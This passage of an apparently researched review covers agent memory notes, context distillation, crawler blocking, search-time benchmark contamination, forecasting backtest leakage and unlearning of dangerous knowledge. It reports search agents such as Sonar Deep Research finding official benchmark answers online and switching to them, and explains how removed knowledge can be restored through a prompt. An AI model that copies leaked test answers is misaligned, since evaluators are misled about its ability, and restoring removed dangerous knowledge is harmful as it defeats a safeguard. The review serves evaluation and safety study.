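1. The generator attempts a task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it.
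2. The reflector examines the attempt and works out what to learn from it.
3. The curator turns these lessons into short new notes.

Ordinary software then adds the notes to the collection and removes near-duplicates. Each note has its own identifier and counts of how often it helped or hurt, so ACE can change one note without rewriting the rest.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. Notes from a set of practice tasks raised the average score on separate test tasks from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score was still 57.2% when the reflector received only the results of running the agent's code, without the correct solutions.

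In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents learn while working through a series of tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, then writes general lessons from the attempt, even if it failed. For the next task, the agent retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and from 54.0% to 57.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems.

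Both experiments tested the notes on tasks the agent had not done before, so the gains carried over, at least to similar work. The evidence that they carry over to unfamiliar work is weaker. On Mind2Web, Ouyang and colleagues tested agents on websites from new subject areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct steps rose from 35.0% to 38.1%, and its share of fully completed tasks only from 1.4% to 1.7%.

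AppWorld has a harder set of tasks that require apps absent from the practice tasks. ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's completion rate on these from 41.5% to 57.3%. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of notes with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, which already scored 72.7% on the harder set. Their own method raised this to 75.8%, a much smaller gain than the 14 points it added on the ordinary AppWorld tasks. Two established methods, including ReasoningBank, slightly lowered the score on the harder set. The newer model may have needed less help with unfamiliar apps, or the notes may have been too specific to the apps they came from.

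Some apparent learning is closer to storing an answer. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on 97 simulated bank-customer requests, each attempted four times. The agents could already search about 700 policy documents, so any gain from notes came on top of ordinary retrieval. Notes based only on whether each attempt succeeded raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the original. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the original.

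The agents in this experiment attempted the same 97 requests again, so the result shows that notes persist between sessions but is weak evidence that they help with new requests. Even with the corrections, Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 requests it had never solved without notes. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

They also tested whether one model can use another's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points with Mistral's notes. Both models were again tested on the requests the notes came from. Tablan and colleagues cite a contrary result from MemCollab, in which one model's notes could make another do worse than it did without notes, because they included habits that suited only the first model. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*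 (2026) presents a successor to ACE whose notes lose less value when a weak model uses notes from a strong one. A company that replaces its model can therefore keep the old notes, but has to test them again with the new model.

### How errors build up in notes

An agent that keeps adding notes will eventually have too many to read, so many systems have a model condense them, which can destroy what the agent learned. In one AppWorld run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed another system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrote all its notes after every task. At step 60 the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next step the model shortened them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

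Damage from updating a model's notes can build up slowly, which makes it harder to notice. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used puzzles that require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. They chose 19 that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes, then showed it the correct solution to each puzzle and had it update a set of notes after each one. After repeated rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, so the repeated rewriting probably caused the drop.

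Starting from puzzles the model had just solved exaggerates the fall, because it solved some of them by luck. A larger version of the experiment mostly avoids this problem. On 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. Luck in choosing the puzzles cannot explain the drop from the first round to the tenth.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let newer models inspect, revise and delete their notes as they saw fit:

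| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best score is expected, since the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below their starting scores, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its own. An evaluator who stopped at each model's best score would have reported a lasting gain for all four.

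The researchers attribute the damage to combining lessons from tasks that only look alike, dropping the conditions under which a lesson applies, and drawing general rules from a few similar cases. Keeping the raw records of past attempts worked about as well as most of the condensed notes they tested. But raw records grow without limit, so they can't be the whole solution.

WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues, links each of an agent's short notes to a summary of the attempt behind it and to the full record of that attempt. The agent opens the full record when a note lacks detail, contradicts another note or comes from a failed attempt. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5% without notes, 87.0% with notes alone and 90.2% when the notes were linked.

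Lee and colleagues also examined 355 failures, across five kinds of notes, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without notes. A language model judged that 52% of the failures came from following a note, most often one that was wrong. The rest had no visible connection to the notes and may have been bad luck. When the agent was rerun without notes, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. With WikiTrace it failed 4.5% of them, so good notes prevented more of these failures than they caused.

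How much notes help also depends on the feedback used to write them. The judge in ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. Without reliable feedback, ACE could make results worse. On a test of labelling figures in financial documents, it lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% when it updated its notes during the test without seeing the right answers.

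### Moving text into the weights

Training the model on the text is the obvious way to make a gain independent of its source, but in one test it barely helped. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked a model with seven billion weights questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% correctly before training on the relevant passage itself and 33.5% afterward.

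Their method, SEAL, has the model first rewrite the passage as a list of statements that follow from it:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative lists.
2. Software trains a separate copy of the model on each list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the list that produced the best copy, so it gets better at writing useful lists.

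Accuracy rose to 39.7% with statements the model wrote before SEAL training, and to 47.0% with statements it wrote after two rounds of training, slightly more than with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model trained on 200 passages together, accuracy was 43.8%. Restating information in several ways seems to help a model store it, but more than half the answers were still wrong, even though the model could understand the passages well when they were in its context.

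Context distillation takes a different approach. A "teacher" model has the document in its context, and a "student", usually a copy of the same model, does not. Training adjusts the student's weights until its predictions resemble the teacher's. The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p_teacher · ln(p_teacher / p_student)

The sum runs over all possible next words. In the returns example, suppose the teacher has the new page in its context and gives "14" a probability of 0.9 and "30" a probability of 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04, and the student gives nearly the same answer as the teacher without the page. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines success as the model behaving as if the document were still in its context.

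The method needs something for the teacher and student to predict. In *RoDeL* (2026), a separate model writes questions about the document and the teacher answers them. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) splits the document instead. The teacher predicts a sentence after reading everything before it, and the student must match those predictions without seeing the earlier text.

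Training on new documents can also damage a model's existing skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on new documents in the ordinary way, its instruction-following score fell by nearly 15 points and its mathematics score by more than 25. With their version of context distillation, both scores fell by less than five points, and the model learned more from the documents. Ordinary training did the most damage to skills the model had gained late in its original training.

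Repeated updates are harder to get right than a single one. When Zweiger and colleagues applied SEAL to one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) warns that distilling one document after another into the same weights can cause severe forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) extends SEAL by checking each update before accepting it. So both notes and weights can deteriorate with repeated updates, although a damaged note is easier to find and delete than a damaged weight.

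Some systems protect the model's other skills by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing each document in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can attach or remove. But the system then has to choose the right adapter for each question, which is again a retrieval problem. An adapter also works only with the model it was made for, whereas a later model can still read an ordinary document.

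### When publishers block AI systems

Publishers can lower a retrieval system's capability by blocking its access to their sites, even if the model stays the same. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask certain crawlers to stay out, but to enforce that request it has to refuse their traffic, often through a company such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare handles more than 16% of internet traffic, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). It began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, and over the next six months, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked ordinary search crawlers.

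The effect depends on which program a site blocks. Blocking a crawler that collects training data keeps a page out of future weights, but today's search tools can still use it. If the site blocks the program that fetches pages during a conversation, it cuts off access to the page immediately. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the websites examined disallowed the crawler of Common Crawl, a major source of training text, in robots.txt, while 6.5% disallowed ChatGPT's fetcher and 6.1% Anthropic's. Some settings do both. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists a Google setting that controls both training and the use of pages as sources for Gemini's answers.

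Cloudflare made the distinction clearer in 2026 by letting sites set separate rules for search, agent and training crawlers (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*). Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that from 15 September the company would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising and pay publishers whose content shapes an AI answer. The new defaults could also have blocked Google's main crawler and so removed sites from Google's results. On the day the defaults took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and still appear in search.

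A system that obeys robots.txt can lose access to more pages than one that ignores it. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before almost every page request, while they saw no such requests from OpenAI's or xAI's. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a user asks for the page. The xAI fetcher also identified itself as an ordinary browser, which makes it harder to block by name. The same line in robots.txt could therefore remove a page from Claude's answers but not from Grok's, and a benchmark would show a difference between them unrelated to the models themselves.

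Chen and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy a system loses when sites block it. A rough calculation suggests that the loss is small for widely reported facts. If 6.5% of sites blocked a fetcher at random, it would miss 6.5% of the facts that appear on only one site, but only 0.03% of those that appear on three. The loss would be greater for exclusive reporting and specialist data. Blocking is also not random, since some news outlets admit only the crawlers of companies that have a licence with them. For questions about same-day news, the worst case is probably close to having no search at all, and the chatbots in the BBC news test were far less accurate without search.

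### Whether an outside store counts as learning

Many researchers reserve the word "learning" for changes to the weights. Zweiger and colleagues call existing language models "powerful but static" and see persistent weight updates as the way to lasting adaptation. One argument for this view is that a model can use knowledge in its weights without first detecting a need to look something up. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) adds that a system must supply outside knowledge again for every query. Removing that knowledge leaves the model exactly as it was before, which suggests that the model itself never improved.

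The other view is that learning should be judged by later behaviour, wherever the information is stored. This resembles the argument about Otto's notebook, but there are also practical reasons for it. Asai and colleagues point out that developers can update a datastore or remove a document from it without retraining the model, and can see which text an answer came from. Tablan and colleagues add that every change to the weights requires training equipment and new safety checks, and risks making the model forget what it had learned.

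Supporters of outside stores do not count every stored note as learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) requires stored changes to remain usable, improve later behaviour and avoid needless damage to existing abilities. The puzzle-solving agents based on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would fail this test after 400 steps, despite having plenty of notes.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning separately for neural networks and for agents. It describes an agent by its model's weights, θ, and the state of the software around the model, s, which includes notes and stored skills. Learning can change either one, so under this description an agent with better notes has improved even if its model has not.

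That is the better way to report such gains because it shows readers what has changed. Taking the notes away returns a model to its earlier state, but so does detaching an adapter, which consists of weights, so the argument from removal proves less than it seems to. Dependability is a separate matter from where the information is stored. A company controls its own weights, datastore and notes, and can back them all up, but it does not control other people's websites. A gain from a private datastore may therefore be nearly as secure as one in the weights, while a gain from live search depends on decisions by thousands of publishers.

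### Which sense matters for which decision

| Decision | What the gain has to survive | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to rely on a system during an outage | Removal of the source | Switch off search and repeat the task |
| Whether to use it for prices, laws or news | Changes in the source | Edit a page and time how long the old answer lasts |
| Whether to let an agent keep notes for months | New sessions and new tasks | Test it regularly on unseen tasks, with and without notes |
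| Whether to replace the model | The move to a later model | Give the new model the old notes, then none |
| Whether to publish the weights | Copying without the datastore | Test the weights alone, then with a library that a recipient could build |

When someone asks an operator to delete their personal data, the aim is for the system to lose whatever it gained from that data. The operator can remove a document from a datastore in one step, but also has to find any notes an agent made from it and any copies a search service has kept. If a developer has trained the model on the document, deleting the original does not change the weights, and removing the information from them may require further training.

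## Benchmark answers that can be found online

A search agent can raise its benchmark score by finding a copy of the benchmark with the answers, but this doesn't help it with other tasks. Developers publish most benchmarks so that others can check and reuse them. Other people then copy the questions to data-sharing sites, study sites and forums, which search engines index.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues coined the term "search-time contamination" for cases where retrieved text contains clues to a question's answer because the text comes from the test itself.

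An older problem is that test questions and their answers get into a model's training text. The model can then give the answers from its weights in a closed-book test, and blocking a website makes no difference. In search-time contamination, the model gets the answer only through its context, so the gain disappears if the agent can no longer find the page. The same question can be contaminated in both ways.

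Legitimate lookup is harder to tell apart from contamination, because in both cases the agent finds a page that helps it answer.

### Where to draw the line

Suppose a medical benchmark describes a 34-year-old baker with a cough and asks for the diagnosis. The question's writer took the details from a published case report. If an agent finds and uses an encyclopedia article on lung diseases among bakers, that is ordinary research, since it still has to work out which disease fits the patient. Using a practice question about the same disease in a different patient is also acceptable, although it may make the diagnosis easier.

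At the other extreme, the agent might find the exact question and its answer on a flashcard page, leaving it nothing to work out.

The case report would exist even if nobody had written the benchmark, so it falls outside Han and colleagues' definition. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does count a question's source article as a form of leakage, because the agent can use it to skip the reasoning. The right view depends on what the score should measure. The report gives away the answer if the benchmark tests diagnosis, but finding it is the task if the benchmark, like BrowseComp, tests the ability to find obscure documents.

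Leakage is hard to interpret on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Wang and colleagues ran 100 of the questions on Valyu, a search agent that can search PubMed, and reported a high rate of leakage (78% in one part of the paper and 65% in another). But the usual form of the test gives the model the abstract to read, so an agent that finds the right abstract has only found what the test normally supplies.

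A forum thread about the baker question is contamination if the thread is about the benchmark, even when nobody posts the official answer, because one well-argued reply may be enough to give the agent the answer. A thread older than the benchmark is harder to classify, because the question's writer may have copied the question from it. In that case the thread does not derive from the benchmark, but the agent can still copy the answer from it. This is probably common in medicine, where several benchmarks reuse exam questions that also appear on study sites.

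A better rule is to count a page as contamination if it lets the system skip the work that the score is meant to measure. The same page can then contaminate one test and be legitimate evidence in another.

### Copies on Hugging Face

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three search agents made by Perplexity, an AI search company, on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. They looked for copies of these benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share models and datasets. They flagged an answer if the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address.

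| Benchmark | Share of answers flagged, by agent |
|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% for all three |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% |

The paper's headline figure of about 3% most closely matches the rate for HLE. Across all nine runs, Han and colleagues flagged 543 of about 25,700 answers, or 2.1%.

This check misses every copy on other sites. It can also raise false alarms, because it looks only at a page's address, not its contents. For HLE, it searches for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". But the agents' logs show that some leaks were real. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found the official one on Hugging Face and switched to it.

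Different versions of *Search-Time Data Contamination* emphasise different effect sizes. On HLE, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on flagged questions than on unflagged ones, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate. The abstract of a later workshop version reports this comparison as a difference of "up to 20%". The two groups contain different questions, so some of the gap could come from the flagged ones being easier.

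The August 2025 abstract instead reports that accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15% when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the questions again. The workshop abstract mentions this fall but not its size. The fall is better evidence because both runs used the same questions. The 15% figure could still be too low if the agents found some of the answers on other sites, or too high if blocking Hugging Face also removed legitimate sources.

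If the 15% means percentage points, a 15-point fall on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall HLE score by about 0.5 points. That is much smaller than the gain from search, which roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's HLE score. It could still change a close ranking, and Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 made a correction of similar size after some answers proved to come from leaked test material, lowering the model's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% and a multi-agent version's from 86.81% to 86.57%.

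The effect was less clear on the other two benchmarks. On SimpleQA, two of the agents answered every flagged question correctly, about seven points better than on the rest. But each had only about 50 flagged questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. On GPQA, the agents did no better on flagged questions than on others. Yet when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research did worse on its flagged GPQA questions, an effect that comparing flagged questions with others had not shown.

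Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. Later pages had therefore helped, although some may have been ordinary articles on the subject rather than leaked answers.

The rate also depends on the search tool. Han and colleagues tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI too, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The 3% therefore describes one company's agents in mid-2025, and other agents' rates could be much higher or lower.

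### Exam questions on study sites

Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face and separated leaks by how much they reveal:

| Level | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that seem to point to a benchmark or question bank | They match the addresses against a list of sites and words |
| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | They find the longest run of text that the page shares with the question, and divide it by the question's length |
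| Explicit answer | The question and its answer together | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compares the page with the question and the official answer |

The first level is very broad. Its word list includes "question", "quiz" and "test", so the URL of a page about blood tests could match. This check flagged 30% to 74% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

The check for explicit answers is much stricter, requiring the page to contain long stretches of the question word for word, along with the answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age does not count, nor does a medical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer. People checked part of the results by hand and found that the language model had detected 83% of the leaks on one benchmark, with no false alarms. On another, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real.

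The main experiment ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open-weight search agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. One set, HLE-149, contains 149 checked biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Accuracy when found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 98% | 94.9% |
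| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 95% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 74% | 40.6% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 89% | 76.2% |

After finding the answer online, the agent was about 95% accurate or better on four of the six benchmarks. Wang and colleagues write that its accuracy exceeded 95% however hard the benchmark, but on MedXpertQA it was 74%, which is still far above the agent's usual score. Websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, which can mislead an agent at first.

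The change was often immediate. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time just before it found the official answer and 90% of the time just after. The 8% figure is artificially low because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer.

A high rate of leakage doesn't always inflate the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search, which left little room to improve, and 99% with it. A few leaks can inflate the score more on a benchmark where the agent would otherwise fail most questions.

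### Are contaminated questions equally hard?

Wang and colleagues estimate how much leaks inflate a score by comparing flagged questions with unflagged ones. They state that this comparison assumes the two groups are about equally hard, but their results suggest that the assumption is often false.

The paper's main result is that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. That number appears to come from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the unflagged questions. But the agent found the official answer to only three of the 149 questions, and counting all three as wrong would lower its score by two points. The rest of the gap comes mostly from 66 questions for which the search results merely included a suspicious web address. The agent got 18 of these right (27%), compared with 16 of the 77 unflagged questions (21%). With so few questions, this difference could easily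 be due to chance.

On MedQA and MedMCQA, the same method gives the opposite result. The agent scored 87.3% on all of MedMCQA and 90.2% on the unflagged questions. Contamination is unlikely to have lowered the overall score, since the agent found a quarter of the answers online. It is more likely that the agent searches longer when a question is hard, and so has more chances to come across a suspicious page. The bias could also run the other way, since a popular exam question may be both widely copied and easy.

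We can roughly estimate how much the leaks raised the MedMCQA score from the 507 questions whose answers the agent found. It got about 481 of them right. If, without the leaks, it would have matched its 85% accuracy on the remaining questions, it would have got 429 right, so the leaks added 2.5 points to the overall score. If it would have matched only the 72% it scored with search switched off, the leaks added 5.4 points. Both estimates depend on a guess about how hard the leaked questions were. Running those questions again without the leaked pages, as Han and colleagues did for Hugging Face, would measure the effect directly.

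### Predicting events that have already happened

Forecasting tests have a similar problem. The proper way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, where they pick a past date, ask the system about events after that date, and try to limit it to information available at the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information gets through.

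Most systems that search during a backtest rely on a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026). They set each filter to the day the question opened and retrieved roughly 100 pages per question. At least one page directly revealed the outcome for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

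They found four ways this happens:

- Someone updates an old page. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article has a box of links to recent news. One from 2016 displayed a headline about a missile launch in December 2023.
- The page gives a wrong date. One page claimed that its last update was in 2020 but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
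- A page leaves something out. A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with documents free of later information, and 0.108 with documents that strongly hinted at the outcome or revealed it.

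The questions were the same each time, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. But the result exaggerates the usual effect, because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave away the outcome, and the model received only those pages. An ordinary search would mix them with others.

Newer search services built for AI agents have the same weakness. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open in September 2026, then repeated the searches for 60 of them after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters on, these later results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% of questions on Serper, 60% on Tavily and 92% on Exa. Exa's filter removed pages with a late date but let through undated pages, which were 61% of its results. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224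 with Tavily's results from before the outcome was known, and 0.080 with Exa's filtered results from afterwards.

Removing every page with later information would not fully solve the problem, because search engines rank old pages by what matters now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only after the pandemic began. A system that sees such results gets a hint about what later became important.

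A model can deduce the answers to some backtest questions without any search. For example, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If a researcher uses that question in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because the outcome is already known and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset allowed this kind of deduction.

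A model can also know the outcome from training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes estimating the effect of this knowledge by comparing questions settled before the model's training cut-off with questions settled after it. The method adjusts for differences in difficulty between the two groups using information that does not depend on the model, such as human forecasts made at the time. Studies of search-time contamination could also adjust for difficulty, for example by recording how many people answer each question correctly without the web.

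### What each remedy gives up

**Blocklists.** Banning a list of sites is the easiest remedy and leaves the rest of the live web available, but it blocks only the copies somebody already knows about. HLE and GPQA both require people to register before downloading them from Hugging Face, but users uploaded open copies anyway. Some also removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that benchmark developers add so that others can detect the test and keep it out of training data. A longer list blocks more copies but also more legitimate pages. If two companies use different lists, they are no longer giving their systems the same test.

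**Fixed collections of documents.** *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaced the live web with 100,195 saved documents. For each BrowseComp question, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the answer and had it find pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. The researchers also added hard negatives to distract the agents.

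When every agent searches the same fixed set of documents, researchers can change one component at a time. For example, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a retriever that matches words and 70.1% with one that compares embeddings. This comparison would be unreliable on the live web, because the search company can change its method at any time.

The drawback is that the test covers less. It keeps only 830 of the 1,266 questions, because the others had incomplete evidence or other problems. The dropped questions may not be a random sample, since a question whose evidence is hard to collect may also be hard to answer. The collection contains only text, so the test does not measure whether an agent can use interactive pages or images. The collection may also favour pages that o3 is good at finding.

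With a fixed document collection, a model can still give answers it learned in training. With no documents, GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions correctly and o3 answered 20%, while none of the other models exceeded 8%. As with MiniMax M2.5, the higher scores could come from training on BrowseComp, as Chen, Ma and colleagues suggest, or from broader knowledge.

ForecastGym applies the same idea to forecasting by saving search results while each question is open and replaying them later. This keeps later information from leaking in, but agents can read only what the recorded searches found. Testing a better way of writing queries requires recording new searches and waiting for the outcomes.

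**Fresh questions.** *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), like LiveBrowseComp, uses questions about recent events. Software groups news articles by event, and GPT-5.1 writes a question that requires information from several articles in a group. A person then checks 200 questions for the main test set and rejects about 15% of those that passed the automatic checks. A release costs about $700 to build, and the researchers plan a new one every quarter.

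On LiveNewsBench, models scored between 3.5% and 21.5% without search, and systems with search scored between 11% and 90%. Models can still guess some answers. When asked which US agency had attacked a dock in Venezuela, several correctly guessed the CIA from its history. But LiveNewsBench depends much less on memory than the older FreshQA, whose questions stay the same while some of the answers change. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74.3% of FreshQA questions and 20.5% of LiveNewsBench questions.

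Fresh questions make scores harder to compare over time. Each release covers different news, so a higher score next quarter could mean a better system or easier questions. LiveNewsBench's questions and answers are also online, where a search agent could find them as easily as those of older benchmarks.

Benchmark developers can keep the questions private and run evaluations on request. This prevents people from uploading copies, but outsiders can no longer look for wrong answers in the key or check whether the questions measure what they should. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when search agents take the test on the live web, because they often put parts of the questions into their queries, which go to a search company.

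Published search logs let others find contamination and correct the score, though they don't prevent it. *Agent2World* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents that write formal models of simulated worlds, compared everything its web-searching agent had retrieved with the correct solutions. It found no shared run of ten tokens on any of three benchmarks. This is good evidence against direct copying, but a paraphrased solution would pass the same check.

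A full log contains the test questions and often the answers, so publishing it can cause another leak. Han and colleagues released their logs so that others could audit the results, but hid the answer in the example they printed. Commercial agents often provide too little information for such an audit. Wang and colleagues could see every step that Tongyi Deep Research took, but only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited pages from the commercial systems. A developer could give the full logs to an independent auditor instead of publishing them, which would protect the questions but require everyone else to trust the auditor.

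## Dangerous-capability tests with and without retrieval

Developers test for dangerous capabilities to find out whether a model could seriously help someone prepare, for example, a biological or cyber attack, and what safeguards it needs before release. If a developer tests a model without search and then sells it with search, the result may understate what people can do with the product. Search can cause the opposite error on a benchmark, where a score can be too high because the system found the answers online.

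### The inability argument

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it is unable to do the harmful thing, whatever anyone asks of it. For harms that depend on specialist knowledge, the argument goes:

1. The model lacks certain knowledge.
2. Causing the harm requires that knowledge.
3. So the deployed system cannot help anyone cause the harm.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is attractive because safety then no longer depends on the model's good behaviour. Someone might get around a model's safeguards, but they can't extract information the model doesn't contain. Developers can try to keep the knowledge out by filtering the training text, or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

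The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about the weights and the conclusion is about the system, which may be able to look the knowledge up. It follows only if we also assume that the knowledge will never reach the model through its context, or that the model could not use it there.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Even if the harm requires the knowledge, the person may already have it and want the model's help with something else, such as planning or finding out why an attempt failed.

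### Tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) explain the problem in *UnUnlearning* with a harmless example. A hypothetical model knows six features (ears, eyes, a tail, being big, having stripes and galloping) and uses them to define three animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big striped cat; and a zebra is big, has stripes and gallops.

Suppose the developer does not want the model to reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes. If a user writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can answer questions about tigers again. The developer could remove stripes as well, but then the model could no longer reason about zebras.

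Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". In slightly simplified notation, they describe it as

M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x)

Here M is the original model, M̂ is the model after knowledge of a subject has been removed, x is a question about that subject, and the prompt is text that puts the knowledge back. With the right prompt, M̂ answers x much as M does.

Better unlearning cannot solve this. Even perfect unlearning would only produce a model identical to one that had never trained on anything about tigers, and that model could also learn what a tiger is from its context. Filtering the training text therefore has the same limitation.

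Shumailov and colleagues offer a thought experiment without measurements, which leaves open who supplies the definition and how much it helps. In their example, the user already knows what a tiger is, so the model tells them nothing secret. With a search tool, the model could fetch the definition for a user who has never heard of tigers. A description like "big striped cat" is easy to understand, but a model given a textbook on an unfamiliar subject might use it badly, and some weak models gain almost nothing from retrieved text.

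Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, since the same text can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

### Models that never read the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary ones on unrelated subjects.

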